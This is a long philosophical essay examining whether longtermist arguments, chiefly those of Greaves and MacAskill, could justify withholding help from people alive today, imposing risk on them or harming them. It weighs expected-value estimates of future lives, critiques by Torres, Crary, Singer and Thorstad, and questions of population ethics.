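# Do Longtermist Views Justify Suffering Today, and Who Holds Them?

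## What longtermism claims and what its critics charge

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. The name dates from about 2017. Steele (2022) credits it to the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, while other accounts credit both him and Toby Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher. The two had earlier helped found effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how a person can do the most good. Longtermists have in mind effects that may arrive thousands or even millions of years from now, far beyond the decades that "long-term" usually means in politics.

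Strong longtermism is the bolder view that far-future effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Greaves and MacAskill give its best-known defence in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They count the far future as starting about a century from now, and they apply the thesis to how a society or an individual spends money that could go to any cause, and to how someone chooses a career. They leave open whether it also holds for other choices, such as whether to have a child.

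Critics object that this reasoning would excuse letting people suffer now, or even making them suffer. Whether they are right depends on how the argument works.

### The parts of the argument

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being summed over everyone who ever lives. Suffering reduces the sum, and it makes no difference when the well-being or suffering occurs. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, test the point about timing with a case in which one person faces torture in ten years and two others face it in a century. You can save either the one or the two, and the choice has no other effects. They think you should save the two, and it is hard to disagree.

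The total view also implies that a world with more happy people is better, because each one adds to the sum, even if nobody who would have existed anyway benefits. Many people resist this implication. On a rival family of views, we should make life go well for whoever exists, but creating additional people is morally neutral however happy they turn out to be. Greaves and MacAskill use the total view in their calculations but do not think their conclusion depends on it, partly because we might affect how well future people live as well as whether there are any.

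Summing also involves aggregation, which means adding up benefits or harms to different people so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Enough mild pleasures could then outweigh one person's agony. Some philosophers reject this outright, and their objection applies to much more than longtermism.

If well-being is what counts, then any sentient being, meaning any creature that can feel pleasure or pain, has a claim to be counted, including hens and pigs. Greaves and MacAskill leave animals out of their calculation to avoid comparing species, though they remark that work against factory farming might do more short-term good per dollar than the best charities for humans. They do include possible digital minds. They use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not, because the leading theories in the philosophy of mind do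 not tie consciousness to biology. Someone can count such minds, should they ever exist, without accepting successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity or that it would be acceptable if it did.

Nobody knows how the future will go, so longtermists usually work with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then add the products. By this rule, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people (an expected value of ten lives) is better than saving nine people for certain, even though nine times out of ten it saves nobody. Since the future might hold vastly more people than the present, even a slight improvement in its prospects can have an enormous expected value.

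Greaves and colleagues use the example of a golf ball on a windy green to explain how someone could improve those prospects on purpose. The wind keeps moving the ball, so a nudge today makes no lasting difference unless the ball drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction would be permanent in the same way. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A famine or war that humanity recovered from would not count, however many people it killed, and much of the critics' anger starts from that distinction.

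### Better options and obligatory ones

The claims so far are about which outcomes or options are better. Philosophers call these axiological claims. Deontic claims are about what we ought to do or may do. An option can be better without being required, as Greaves and colleagues show with a pair of cases. In the first, a child asks you to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Her joy would exceed your annoyance at ruined clothes, so wading in is the better option, but you do nothing wrong by staying dry. In the second, the child is drowning, and you are obliged to wade in.

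Ordinary morality includes at least two reasons why the better option is not always obligatory. A personal prerogative is a permission to give your own life and projects more weight than impartial concern would, and it explains why you may leave the football where it is. A side-constraint is a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, that limits what we may do even for a better outcome. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones.

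It might therefore be true that far-future effects matter most to the value of our options and false that we ought to act accordingly, a possibility that Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, takes up. Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
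2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best, which (given the axiological thesis) means one that is close to the best for the far future.

The condition about side-constraints matters a great deal for the critics' charge, but the more popular chapter that the same two philosophers wrote with Elliott Thornley lacks it. The chapter's principle is that we must take an action if its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Unlike the 2021 working paper's version, that principle, taken alone, would oblige someone to kill an innocent person for a large enough gain, provided the killer lost little by it.

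Greaves and MacAskill similarly restrict their claims about value. They compare the best that money can do for the near future with the best it can do for the far future *without net harm in the near future*, so their case never relies on options that leave the near future worse off overall. But because the restriction covers only net harm, it would still allow a policy that hurt some living people and helped others more.

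### From Parfit to the Oxford volume

The modern discussion goes back to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of the book, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills them all. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second would also prevent everything that later generations might have become.

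Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In 2003 he argued that total utilitarianism (roughly, the total view plus the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome) implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions, that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. Greaves and MacAskill then tried to make a case that people who reject utilitarianism could also accept. Without utilitarian premises, longtermism cannot be dismissed just by refuting utilitarianism, but longtermists can also refuse the killings that a strict utilitarian might have to approve.

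Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) introduced general readers to the idea of existential risk, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) became a best-seller. Three months after MacAskill's book came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest backers, and press coverage turned hostile.

Academic work continued with *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a 608-page Oxford volume that gathers supporters and critics from philosophy, economics, psychology, law and other fields. One chapter, Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguishes the modest thesis that the standard arguments support from a broader one. The broader thesis is that the far future determines the value of our options in all or nearly all choices, and will continue to for decades, even after heavy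 investment in longtermist causes. Greaves and Tarsney observe that many critics worry about the broader thesis. They reach no firm conclusion about which thesis is more plausible.

Longtermists have also shifted some of their attention from whether humanity survives to how good its future would be, which is the subject of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Public argument has moved towards effective altruism as a whole. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* (2026), Smith noted with amusement that national newspapers had discovered the movement as the debate over AI regulation heated up.

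### The charge

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has made this charge more persistently and forcefully than anyone. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres's 2021 essay in Current Affairs (longtermists dispute its use of quotations), imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting ten billion future people, a tiny fraction of the 10²³ who might live if humanity spread through its region of space. Torres concludes that a longtermist must choose the ten billion. That doesn't follow without figures for how much each future person gains and how likely the plan is to work, which an expected-value calculation needs and Torres doesn't give. But the worry remains, because if the future population is large enough, the calculation can still favor future people even when the benefit and the probability are much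 smaller.

The philosopher Alice Crary goes further in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy. Crary argues that if even a fractional improvement in humanity's chance of survival is a massive moral achievement, it "would justify almost any means", including steps that led to the suffering and death of millions in the near term. Crary accepts that not all longtermists contemplate such steps, but objects that even those who oppose them have few safeguards to keep their calculations from leading to them.

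The strongest combined case starts from the claim that more total well-being is better, whoever has it and whenever they live. On that view, a small rise in the chance of a vast, happy future has more expected value than sparing any number of people alive today from any misery. Longtermists say that moral rules and permissions give way when enough is at stake, and by their own figures more is at stake here than in any emergency in history. The conclusion is that we may let living people suffer for the sake of the future, and may also make them suffer if that future is big enough.

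Greaves and MacAskill would stop at the third step. They hold only that *comparatively minor* constraints and prerogatives give way, and they allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. Critics who call this stopping point arbitrary have to show why, and longtermists have to defend it with more than an assurance that they personally dislike atrocities.

Peter Singer makes a different accusation, which carries extra weight because he is a utilitarian whose work inspired effective altruism. In a 2021 column for Project Syndicate, he agrees with Torres that judging everything by its bearing on existential risk can make present problems seem almost negligible, while providing a rationale for almost anything that improves our odds of spreading beyond Earth. He compares this to Marx's vision of communism as the goal of all human history, which gave Lenin and Stalin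 a justification for their crimes. Singer does not suggest that any current longtermist would condone atrocities, but adds that Marx never contemplated a regime of terror either. Torres similarly warns in *Against longtermism* that putting humanity's potential above everything else could appreciably raise the probability that people alive today and in the near future suffer extreme harm.

Crary's accusation is mainly about what follows from longtermism's premises, and careful reading can largely settle it. Singer and Torres are predicting what believers, or people who borrow their language, might do. The communist precedent shows that a grand goal can serve as an excuse for harm, but not how often it does, and plenty of people with grand goals have harmed nobody. Singer's own advice is mild. He recommends reducing the risk of extinction and preferring means that also help people alive now.

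### Withheld help, imposed risk and direct harm

The charge covers several quite different acts, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same. People today can be worse off for the sake of the future in three ways.

*Withheld help.* A donor has $4,000, which Greaves and MacAskill take as roughly the cost of saving one life with insecticide-treated bednets in a malarial region. The donor instead gives the money to research on preventing pandemics that could end humanity, and a child who would have slept under a net dies of malaria.

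*Imposed risk.* Suppose a government lets a laboratory in a crowded city grow dangerous viruses, hoping to have vaccines ready for a pandemic they might cause. Nobody intends any harm, and perhaps none occurs, but the neighbours now live with the risk of a leak, and nobody asked for their consent.

Greaves and MacAskill consider whether strong longtermism would justify direct harm. Their example is the French Revolution, which may have done good in the long run by making the world more liberal and democratic. They argue that this would not justify the guillotine, because the side-constraint against such serious harm may be absolute or nearly so, and because France could have had liberal democracy without the Terror.

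A view can permit giving to one good cause over another and still forbid killing without contradiction, because no rule comparable to the one against killing governs how people choose between good causes. Few people call it an atrocity when someone buys a new car instead of bednets. A critic who shows that longtermists would spend the bednet money elsewhere has therefore not shown that they would kill for the future. Nor does a longtermist's renunciation of killing justify that spending choice to the parents of the child with malaria. Imposing risk falls between these cases and is harder to judge, since a ban on exposing others to any danger would rule out driving to work.

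A single dispute can fall under more than one heading. Torres objects that longtermists take climate change too lightly because it probably won't wipe out humanity. A philanthropist who funds other causes for that reason withholds help from people threatened by floods and heatwaves, while a government that relaxed its emissions limits for the same reason would be imposing a risk on them.

### The questions to settle

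Some of the remaining questions are philosophical. How much do future lives count against present ones, given how uncertain the future is? If they count for very little, the charge is much weaker, because nobody would have a longtermist reason to sacrifice anyone. If they count for a lot, can any amount of future good outweigh one person's severe suffering? And if it can, would that make it permissible to harm people now, or only to help them less?

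The next questions are empirical. What would people alive today lose if money and effort moved towards the far future? Which of these losses do longtermist authors endorse in their writing, and how many people share their views? Do proponents accept losses for themselves, or only for others? The last question, how to judge their conduct, needs separate treatment because people often behave better or worse than their theories.

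## Calculating how much future lives count against present ones

Longtermists give a future life the same weight as a present one. Economists say that someone who cares less about well-being merely because it comes later has a positive rate of pure time preference. Even at a low rate of 1% a year, a life five centuries from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today, and sparing one person torture in ten years matters more than sparing two people in a hundred years.

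Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails if the rate is even modestly above zero. They point out that almost all moral philosophers favour zero, though only 38% of the economists in a survey they cite agreed. The torture case is a better defence of a zero rate than either group's opinion. Someone might still give contemporaries more weight, as most people do their friends, without thinking that dates matter in themselves. But counting each contemporary ten or a hundred times would change little if future people outnumber us by enough.

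### How many people may be yet to come

The argument also appears as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford, 2025), but the figures here come from the 2021 paper. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimated how long civilisation might last in each and how many lives it could support per century. Multiplying these two estimates gives the number of future lives.

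| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest number, 10¹⁴, is a hundred trillion, or more than 12,000 future people for everyone alive now.

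The largest scenario nearly always dominates the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, a hundred times as many as a Solar System full of digital minds would add if it were certain. Pessimism about the other scenarios barely matters, and even a 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves the total.

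Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. Because some readers will distrust a case that depends on slim chances of galactic settlement, they also test it at 10¹⁸ and at a "restricted" 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to digital minds or life beyond Earth. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, reaches 10¹⁴ differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century. The restricted estimate matters most because a sceptic about space travel can accept it.

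All these calculations assume that future lives would on average be well worth living, and that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, which some philosophers deny.

### What a billion dollars buys

A vast future gives us a reason to act only if we can affect it. Most effects of our actions fade or become impossible to foresee, so Greaves and MacAskill agree that the near future matters more in many decisions. They look for exceptions in "persistent states", which tend to last once the world enters them, such as extinction.

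Their benefit-ratio condition is that the most expected good we can do for the far future *without net near-future harm* is many times the most we can do for the near future. They base the near-future figure on bednets, which they estimate save one life per $4,000. A billion dollars' worth would save 250,000 people if the cost per life didn't rise as the programme grew.

If 10¹⁴ people will live provided we avoid extinction, the same money would have to reduce the risk of extinction by only 2.5 in a billion to do as much good, because that fraction of 10¹⁴ is 250,000. If only 10¹⁰ people will live, it would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times as much.

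The table shows Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of expected future lives per $100 for three kinds of spending. For comparison, $100 spent on bednets saves an expected 0.025 present lives.

| Spending | With 10²⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
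| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid row uses a 1-in-150-million chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century. It assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. The pandemic estimate uses an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 for the century and assumes that spending $250 billion would reduce that risk by 1%.

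On the restricted estimate, only AI safety spending does more good per dollar than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions mean the spending would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists here. The 0.1% is well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give in the surveys they cite, but the effect of the spending is their own guess.

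*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists call AI the leading existential risk of the century, so doubts about the arguments for AI catastrophe also weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, health or climate relatively more attractive. But the doubts would have to be large to change the comparison, because with 10¹⁴ future lives, the AI estimate could be a thousand times too high and spending on AI risk would still do more expected good than spending on bednets.

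AI also matters to the argument because it might determine how well future people live. A dictator with an AI police force could make a regime permanent without reducing the population. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still want to prevent such a regime.

The comparison leaves out any effect that saving a child from malaria has on later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill think it possible, though unlikely, that bednets are the best way to help the far future. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) concludes that it is not in standard population models. If this is right, longtermists have less reason to pass over other causes.

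### What the clause about harm does

The words "without net near-future harm" look like a moral safeguard. In the appendix to the 2021 paper, they do a narrower job.

Call the largest near-future benefit on offer N\*, and the largest far-future benefit available without net near-term harm F′. The benefit-ratio condition is that F′ is at least n times N\*. Suppose n is 10, and consider any option that achieves at least 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit:

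1. The harmless option that yields F′ is worth at least F′ overall, so any option within 90% of the best is worth at least 0.9F′.
2. No option does more than N\* for the near future, and N\* is at most a tenth of F′.
3. So at least 0.8F′ of the option's value lies in the far future, which is at least eight times N\*.

Every near-best option therefore does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future. In general, the multiple is (1 − ε)n − 1, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best. This result covers all options, including harmful ones.

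Greaves and MacAskill also want to show that whatever is near-best overall is near-best for the far future. They prove this only after removing every option that does net harm in the near term. Without this restriction, the claim can fail. For example, a research grant might do 100 units of good for the far future and nothing for the near future, while a ruthless policy might do 1,000 units of good for the far future but 950 units of harm in the near term. The policy is far better for the far future, but the grant is better overall, by 100 to 50.

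If the ruthless policy loses only 50 units in the near term, its total is 950, and it beats the grant on both counts. The clause excludes the policy from the comparison, but nothing in the proof ranks it lower, and on the total view it would be the best option if it were included. Greaves and MacAskill call the restriction innocuous in context, and it is innocuous for choosing between charities. But a critic who asks about atrocities needs an answer about what we may do, rather than about which outcome is better.

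Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy, and that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on it.

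The AI figures above suggest how that could be true. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by one in 100,000 saves, in expectation, about 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $12,500 each. That is worse value than bednets but far cheaper per life saved than many safety measures in rich countries. A government could justify the spending to its own citizens without appealing to benefits in the distant future.

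### Delay against risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) advised utilitarians to maximise safety rather than speed, although the same large numbers might seem to favour haste. He observed that for every year we fail to settle space, an enormous number of happy lives that could have existed never do.

Bostrom calculates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it reduces existential risk by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a one-point rise in the probability of a future lasting more than a billion years is worth more than ten million years of that future. Anything we do now might bring settlement forward by only years or decades.

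This calculation does not support rushing a dangerous technology into use for the sake of future billions, but it could still lead to harm for people alive today. A government that delayed a technology for fifty years to make it safer would be following Bostrom's advice, and people who could have benefited from the technology would die before it was released.

### Whether humanity will last

Critics can dispute either the moral or the factual assumptions behind these calculations. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suspects that the moral principles needed to reject longtermism are harder to accept than longtermism itself, and that factual objections are more promising.

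In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad, who co-edited the Oxford volume, argues that longtermists often confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all time, ignore the risk that remains after they have acted, and neglect how populations grow. Correcting these mistakes substantially lowers the value of reducing existential risk, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for longtermism.

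Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the cumulative risk that humanity never settles space, which is much harder to achieve than a one-point reduction in this century's risk. If every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another thousand centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would barely improve those odds, because each of the other 999 centuries would still carry a 1% risk.

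Background risk also shrinks the advantage of reducing extinction risk over buying bednets. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and each century carries a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it will on average see five more, counting the one in which it dies out. That makes 50 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion. Spending a billion dollars to reduce this century's risk by one in 100,000 would then save 500,000 expected future lives, twice as many as bednets would save now. With 100 trillion future lives, it would save 4,000 times as many as bednets.

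At an extreme risk of 50% per century, bednets would be the better choice. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. Many people expect the opposite, since a greater danger seems more urgent. But in this simple model, removing this century's risk completely is worth one century of human life whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also a shorter future to gain.

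Slow settlement of space reduces the benefit further. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper applies the point to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If each planet takes a thousand years to settle, reducing existential risk is the better choice in the model only while the chance of extinction stays below about 0.145% per century. Many longtermists think the risk is already higher than that.

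*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from a longtermist blogger, calls Thorstad's objections thoughtful but rejects the conclusion. The usual answer is that the danger may not last. We may be living through an unusually risky period, after which better defences or settlement across many planets would make people almost safe. Nobody has to be confident of this, because Thornley's calculation shows that a 0.1% chance of a safe billion years is enough to restore the 10¹⁴ lives of the restricted estimate.

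The reply's arithmetic works. Rejecting it requires being extremely sure that the risk will never fall to almost nothing, and it is hard to see what could make anyone so sure. But a longtermist who relies on this reply can no longer claim to need only modest assumptions about the future, because the advantage over bednets now comes mostly from a long, safe era that may well never arrive.

### Cluelessness

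Humanity may last, but we may not be able to tell what would help it. Going to the shops today can slightly change when other people meet or conceive, and so which children are born. After some centuries, the whole population may be made up of different people, for better or worse. The philosopher James Lenman and others have argued that facts like these undermine any attempt to choose what is best overall.

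Greaves and MacAskill answer that such effects cancel out when we compare expected values, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Spending on AI safety is different because its supporters have a specific effect in mind, and it would be too pessimistic to think that they are no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

Greaves and MacAskill give a troubling example from the Middle Ages. They suggest that someone who wanted to improve the far future at that time might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. Such a person would probably not have thought of speeding up science. The projects we favour today may look no wiser in 800 years.

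They reply that we can add a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", to our calculations. Learning more might change the answer, but that is true of every decision, and we still have to act on what we know. This defends the method against a charge of incoherence. But the medieval longtermist could have added a catch-all too, and it would have done little to protect the victims. The example gives us a good reason to distrust long-range calculations that recommend hurting people, since the harm is certain and the benefit depends on a theory that later generations may find absurd. It gives us much less reason to distrust calculations that recommend looking for asteroids.

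A simpler objection is that the numbers are arbitrary, and Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with it. If we use the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, and assume that the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001% and that a billion dollars prevents only 0.001% of such catastrophes, then AI safety spending saves 0.001 lives per $100. Bednets save 25 times as many. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to be that pessimistic about everything at once, but acknowledge that others disagree.

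Some philosophers would use a range of probabilities where the evidence is this thin. If the range included the pessimistic numbers, neither bednets nor AI safety would be definitely better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include them, though they are less confident of this.

Other people prefer known odds. If there were a prize for drawing a red ball, many would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Funding bednets is like drawing from the first urn. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should worry about how uncertain the world's fate is rather than how uncertain their own contribution is, and the danger of extinction is uncertain whether or not anyone prepares for a pandemic.

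A donor who finds all the estimates too weak could pay for research to improve them, or invest the money until a better opportunity comes along. Greaves and MacAskill think these options make their case much harder to defeat, because an opponent must be nearly certain that nothing worthwhile will ever turn up. That is a fair point about expected value, but it also means that ignorance about the far future can become a reason to withhold money indefinitely from people who need it now.

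### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option. But it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

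A related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, makes the problem look worse. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with magical riches. You don't believe him, but if you grant any chance that the promise is true, and your doubt doesn't grow as fast as the promised reward, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Always taking the better bet would therefore make you easy to rob, so something is wrong with that rule.

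The rule is surprisingly hard to fix. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas start with a guaranteed benefit and replace it, step by step, with gambles that each look better than the last. If each step multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of winning by 1% of its current value, the chance of winning after about 2,750 steps is one in a trillion.

If you accept every step, and think that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, you must prefer the last gamble to the certain benefit. Refusing a step means holding that no increase in the prize could make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas show that such timidity has strange consequences of its own. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value, partly because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly.

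They also deny that their case depends on probabilities small enough to ignore. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would give a society a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times the risk of death on that ride.

The helmet example shows that we shouldn't round such chances down to zero. But a helmet is cheap, and the $1 billion could have saved 250,000 people from malaria. A society that chose AI safety over bednets would very probably lose those lives and get nothing in return. That might be the right choice if the future is as large as longtermists think, but it needs a far stronger defence than wearing a helmet does.

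Individual donors are in an even weaker position, as Greaves and MacAskill recognise. If the chance of success scales with the amount given, a $10,000 gift to AI safety has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe. The same gift would buy enough bednets to save two or three people.

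## Deciding whether future good can outweigh one person's suffering

An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. It makes sense to say that twenty more years of life outweigh the pain of an operation when the same person gets both. But a child who dies of malaria gets nothing in return when somebody born in the year 5000 benefits.

A longtermist who says that the benefit still outweighs the death may have to assume that creating happy people is a gain, that happiness in one life can make up for misery in another, or that many small or improbable benefits can add up to more than one person's life. Philosophers have challenged all of these assumptions, but longtermism depends on some more than others.

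### Whether creating happy people is a gain

On the total view, extinction is a catastrophe mostly because of the people who never get to live. The view also implies that, however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

People who think that extra happy lives are morally neutral avoid this conclusion. For them, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the absence of later generations would be no further loss. They can still be longtermists. Wilkinson points out that vast numbers of people will probably live after us whatever we do, so a chance to improve their lives matters enormously even if adding more people has no value.

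Many people think that we have no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but that we do have a reason not to have one who would live in agony. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, and Wilkinson cites work by Teruji Thomas showing that several theories that include it lead to longtermism.

Person-affecting views are a bigger obstacle. On these views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone, but our choices change who will exist. In Parfit's example of this "non-identity problem", a community picks a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Without the policy, different people would have been born, so if the victims' lives were worth living, the policy did not make them worse off. Most people still think the community wronged them.

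*On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (Unruh, 2024) discusses two solutions. One is to redefine harm, so that a policy harms people if it leaves them below some absolute level of well-being. The other, which Gosseries prefers, is to separate harm from justice. He thinks the risky policy may harm nobody and still be unjust, because it distributes benefits and burdens unfairly between generations.

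Unruh doubts that this separation solves the problem. The risky policy is unjust, and so is one that would injure people who will exist whatever we choose. But only the second policy harms anyone in the ordinary sense, which gives us an additional reason to avoid it. Unruh suggests that this might justify giving less weight to the well-being of distant generations.

A modest discount of this kind would change little if future people are as numerous as longtermists expect. To defeat longtermism, a critic would have to hold that people whose existence depends on our choices count for nothing, or almost nothing. I doubt many critics would accept the implication that it is fine to bury waste that will maim everyone born three centuries from now if doing so makes electricity slightly cheaper today.

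The table shows which longtermist aims we have reason to pursue under each view. It leaves out the deaths of people alive today, which matter under every view.

| View | Making sure that future people exist | Making whoever exists better off | Preventing lives of agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutrality about extra happy lives | No | Yes, if it doesn't matter who they are | Yes |
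| Strict person-affecting view | No | Hardly ever, since our choices change who exists | Only if existing can be worse for someone than never existing |
| Person-affecting view with the procreation asymmetry | No | Depends on the version | Yes |

The case for preventing extinction therefore depends on population ethics much more than the case for preventing a permanent dictatorship does. Rejecting the total view removes one reason for putting the future first but leaves others that could be just as demanding.

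### Whether happiness can make up for agony

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone. Taken literally, this is negative utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that, on this view, we ought to end all sentient life in an instant if we could.

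Other views give suffering priority without denying that happiness matters. *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, includes Clark Wolf's view that happiness has value of its own but cannot cancel out suffering. The Center also asks readers to imagine adding a great many mildly happy beings to a world where billions suffer extremely. On the total view, adding enough of them would make this world good and worth creating, which many people find hard to believe.

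On a lexical view, some evils take absolute priority over everything else, much as a word's first letter does in a dictionary. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives such a view from two claims that seem plausible to many people:

- **Agony:** some number of lives of terrible agony, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- **Happy lives:** however many happy lives we add to the world, the result is worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if each is only slightly bad.

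Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose one life of agony were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion million. That contradicts the claim about agony, and the same would happen with any other number in place of a million. So one life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
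2. By the claim about happy lives, adding any number of happy lives along with enough slightly bad ones makes the world worse.
3. One life of agony is worse than all of those slightly bad lives. So adding the happy lives along with a single life of agony also makes the world worse.

No amount of happiness could then make up for one such life. Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and thinks its worst drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since in any long future someone will almost certainly be in agony. A defender could reserve the term "agony" for suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever endure it. They could also reply that the conclusion is only about which outcomes are better, and that we may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

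Supporters of the total view should be careful with the objection about extinction, because their view implies that painlessly killing everyone would be an improvement if a larger and happier population took our place.

Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations doesn't help much. It might then take ten billion lives of agony, rather than one, to spoil an otherwise blissful future. But Mogensen cites an estimate that 10²⁸ people are still to come, and ten billion would be only one in a quintillion of them.

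A supporter of the total view rejects the claim about agony, and so accepts that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of torment. One could instead reject the claim about happy lives and hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen notes that this could affect how we judge the world today. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. If their lives were slightly bad, such lives might together outweigh the best human lives, unless some human lives are good enough to outweigh any number of them.

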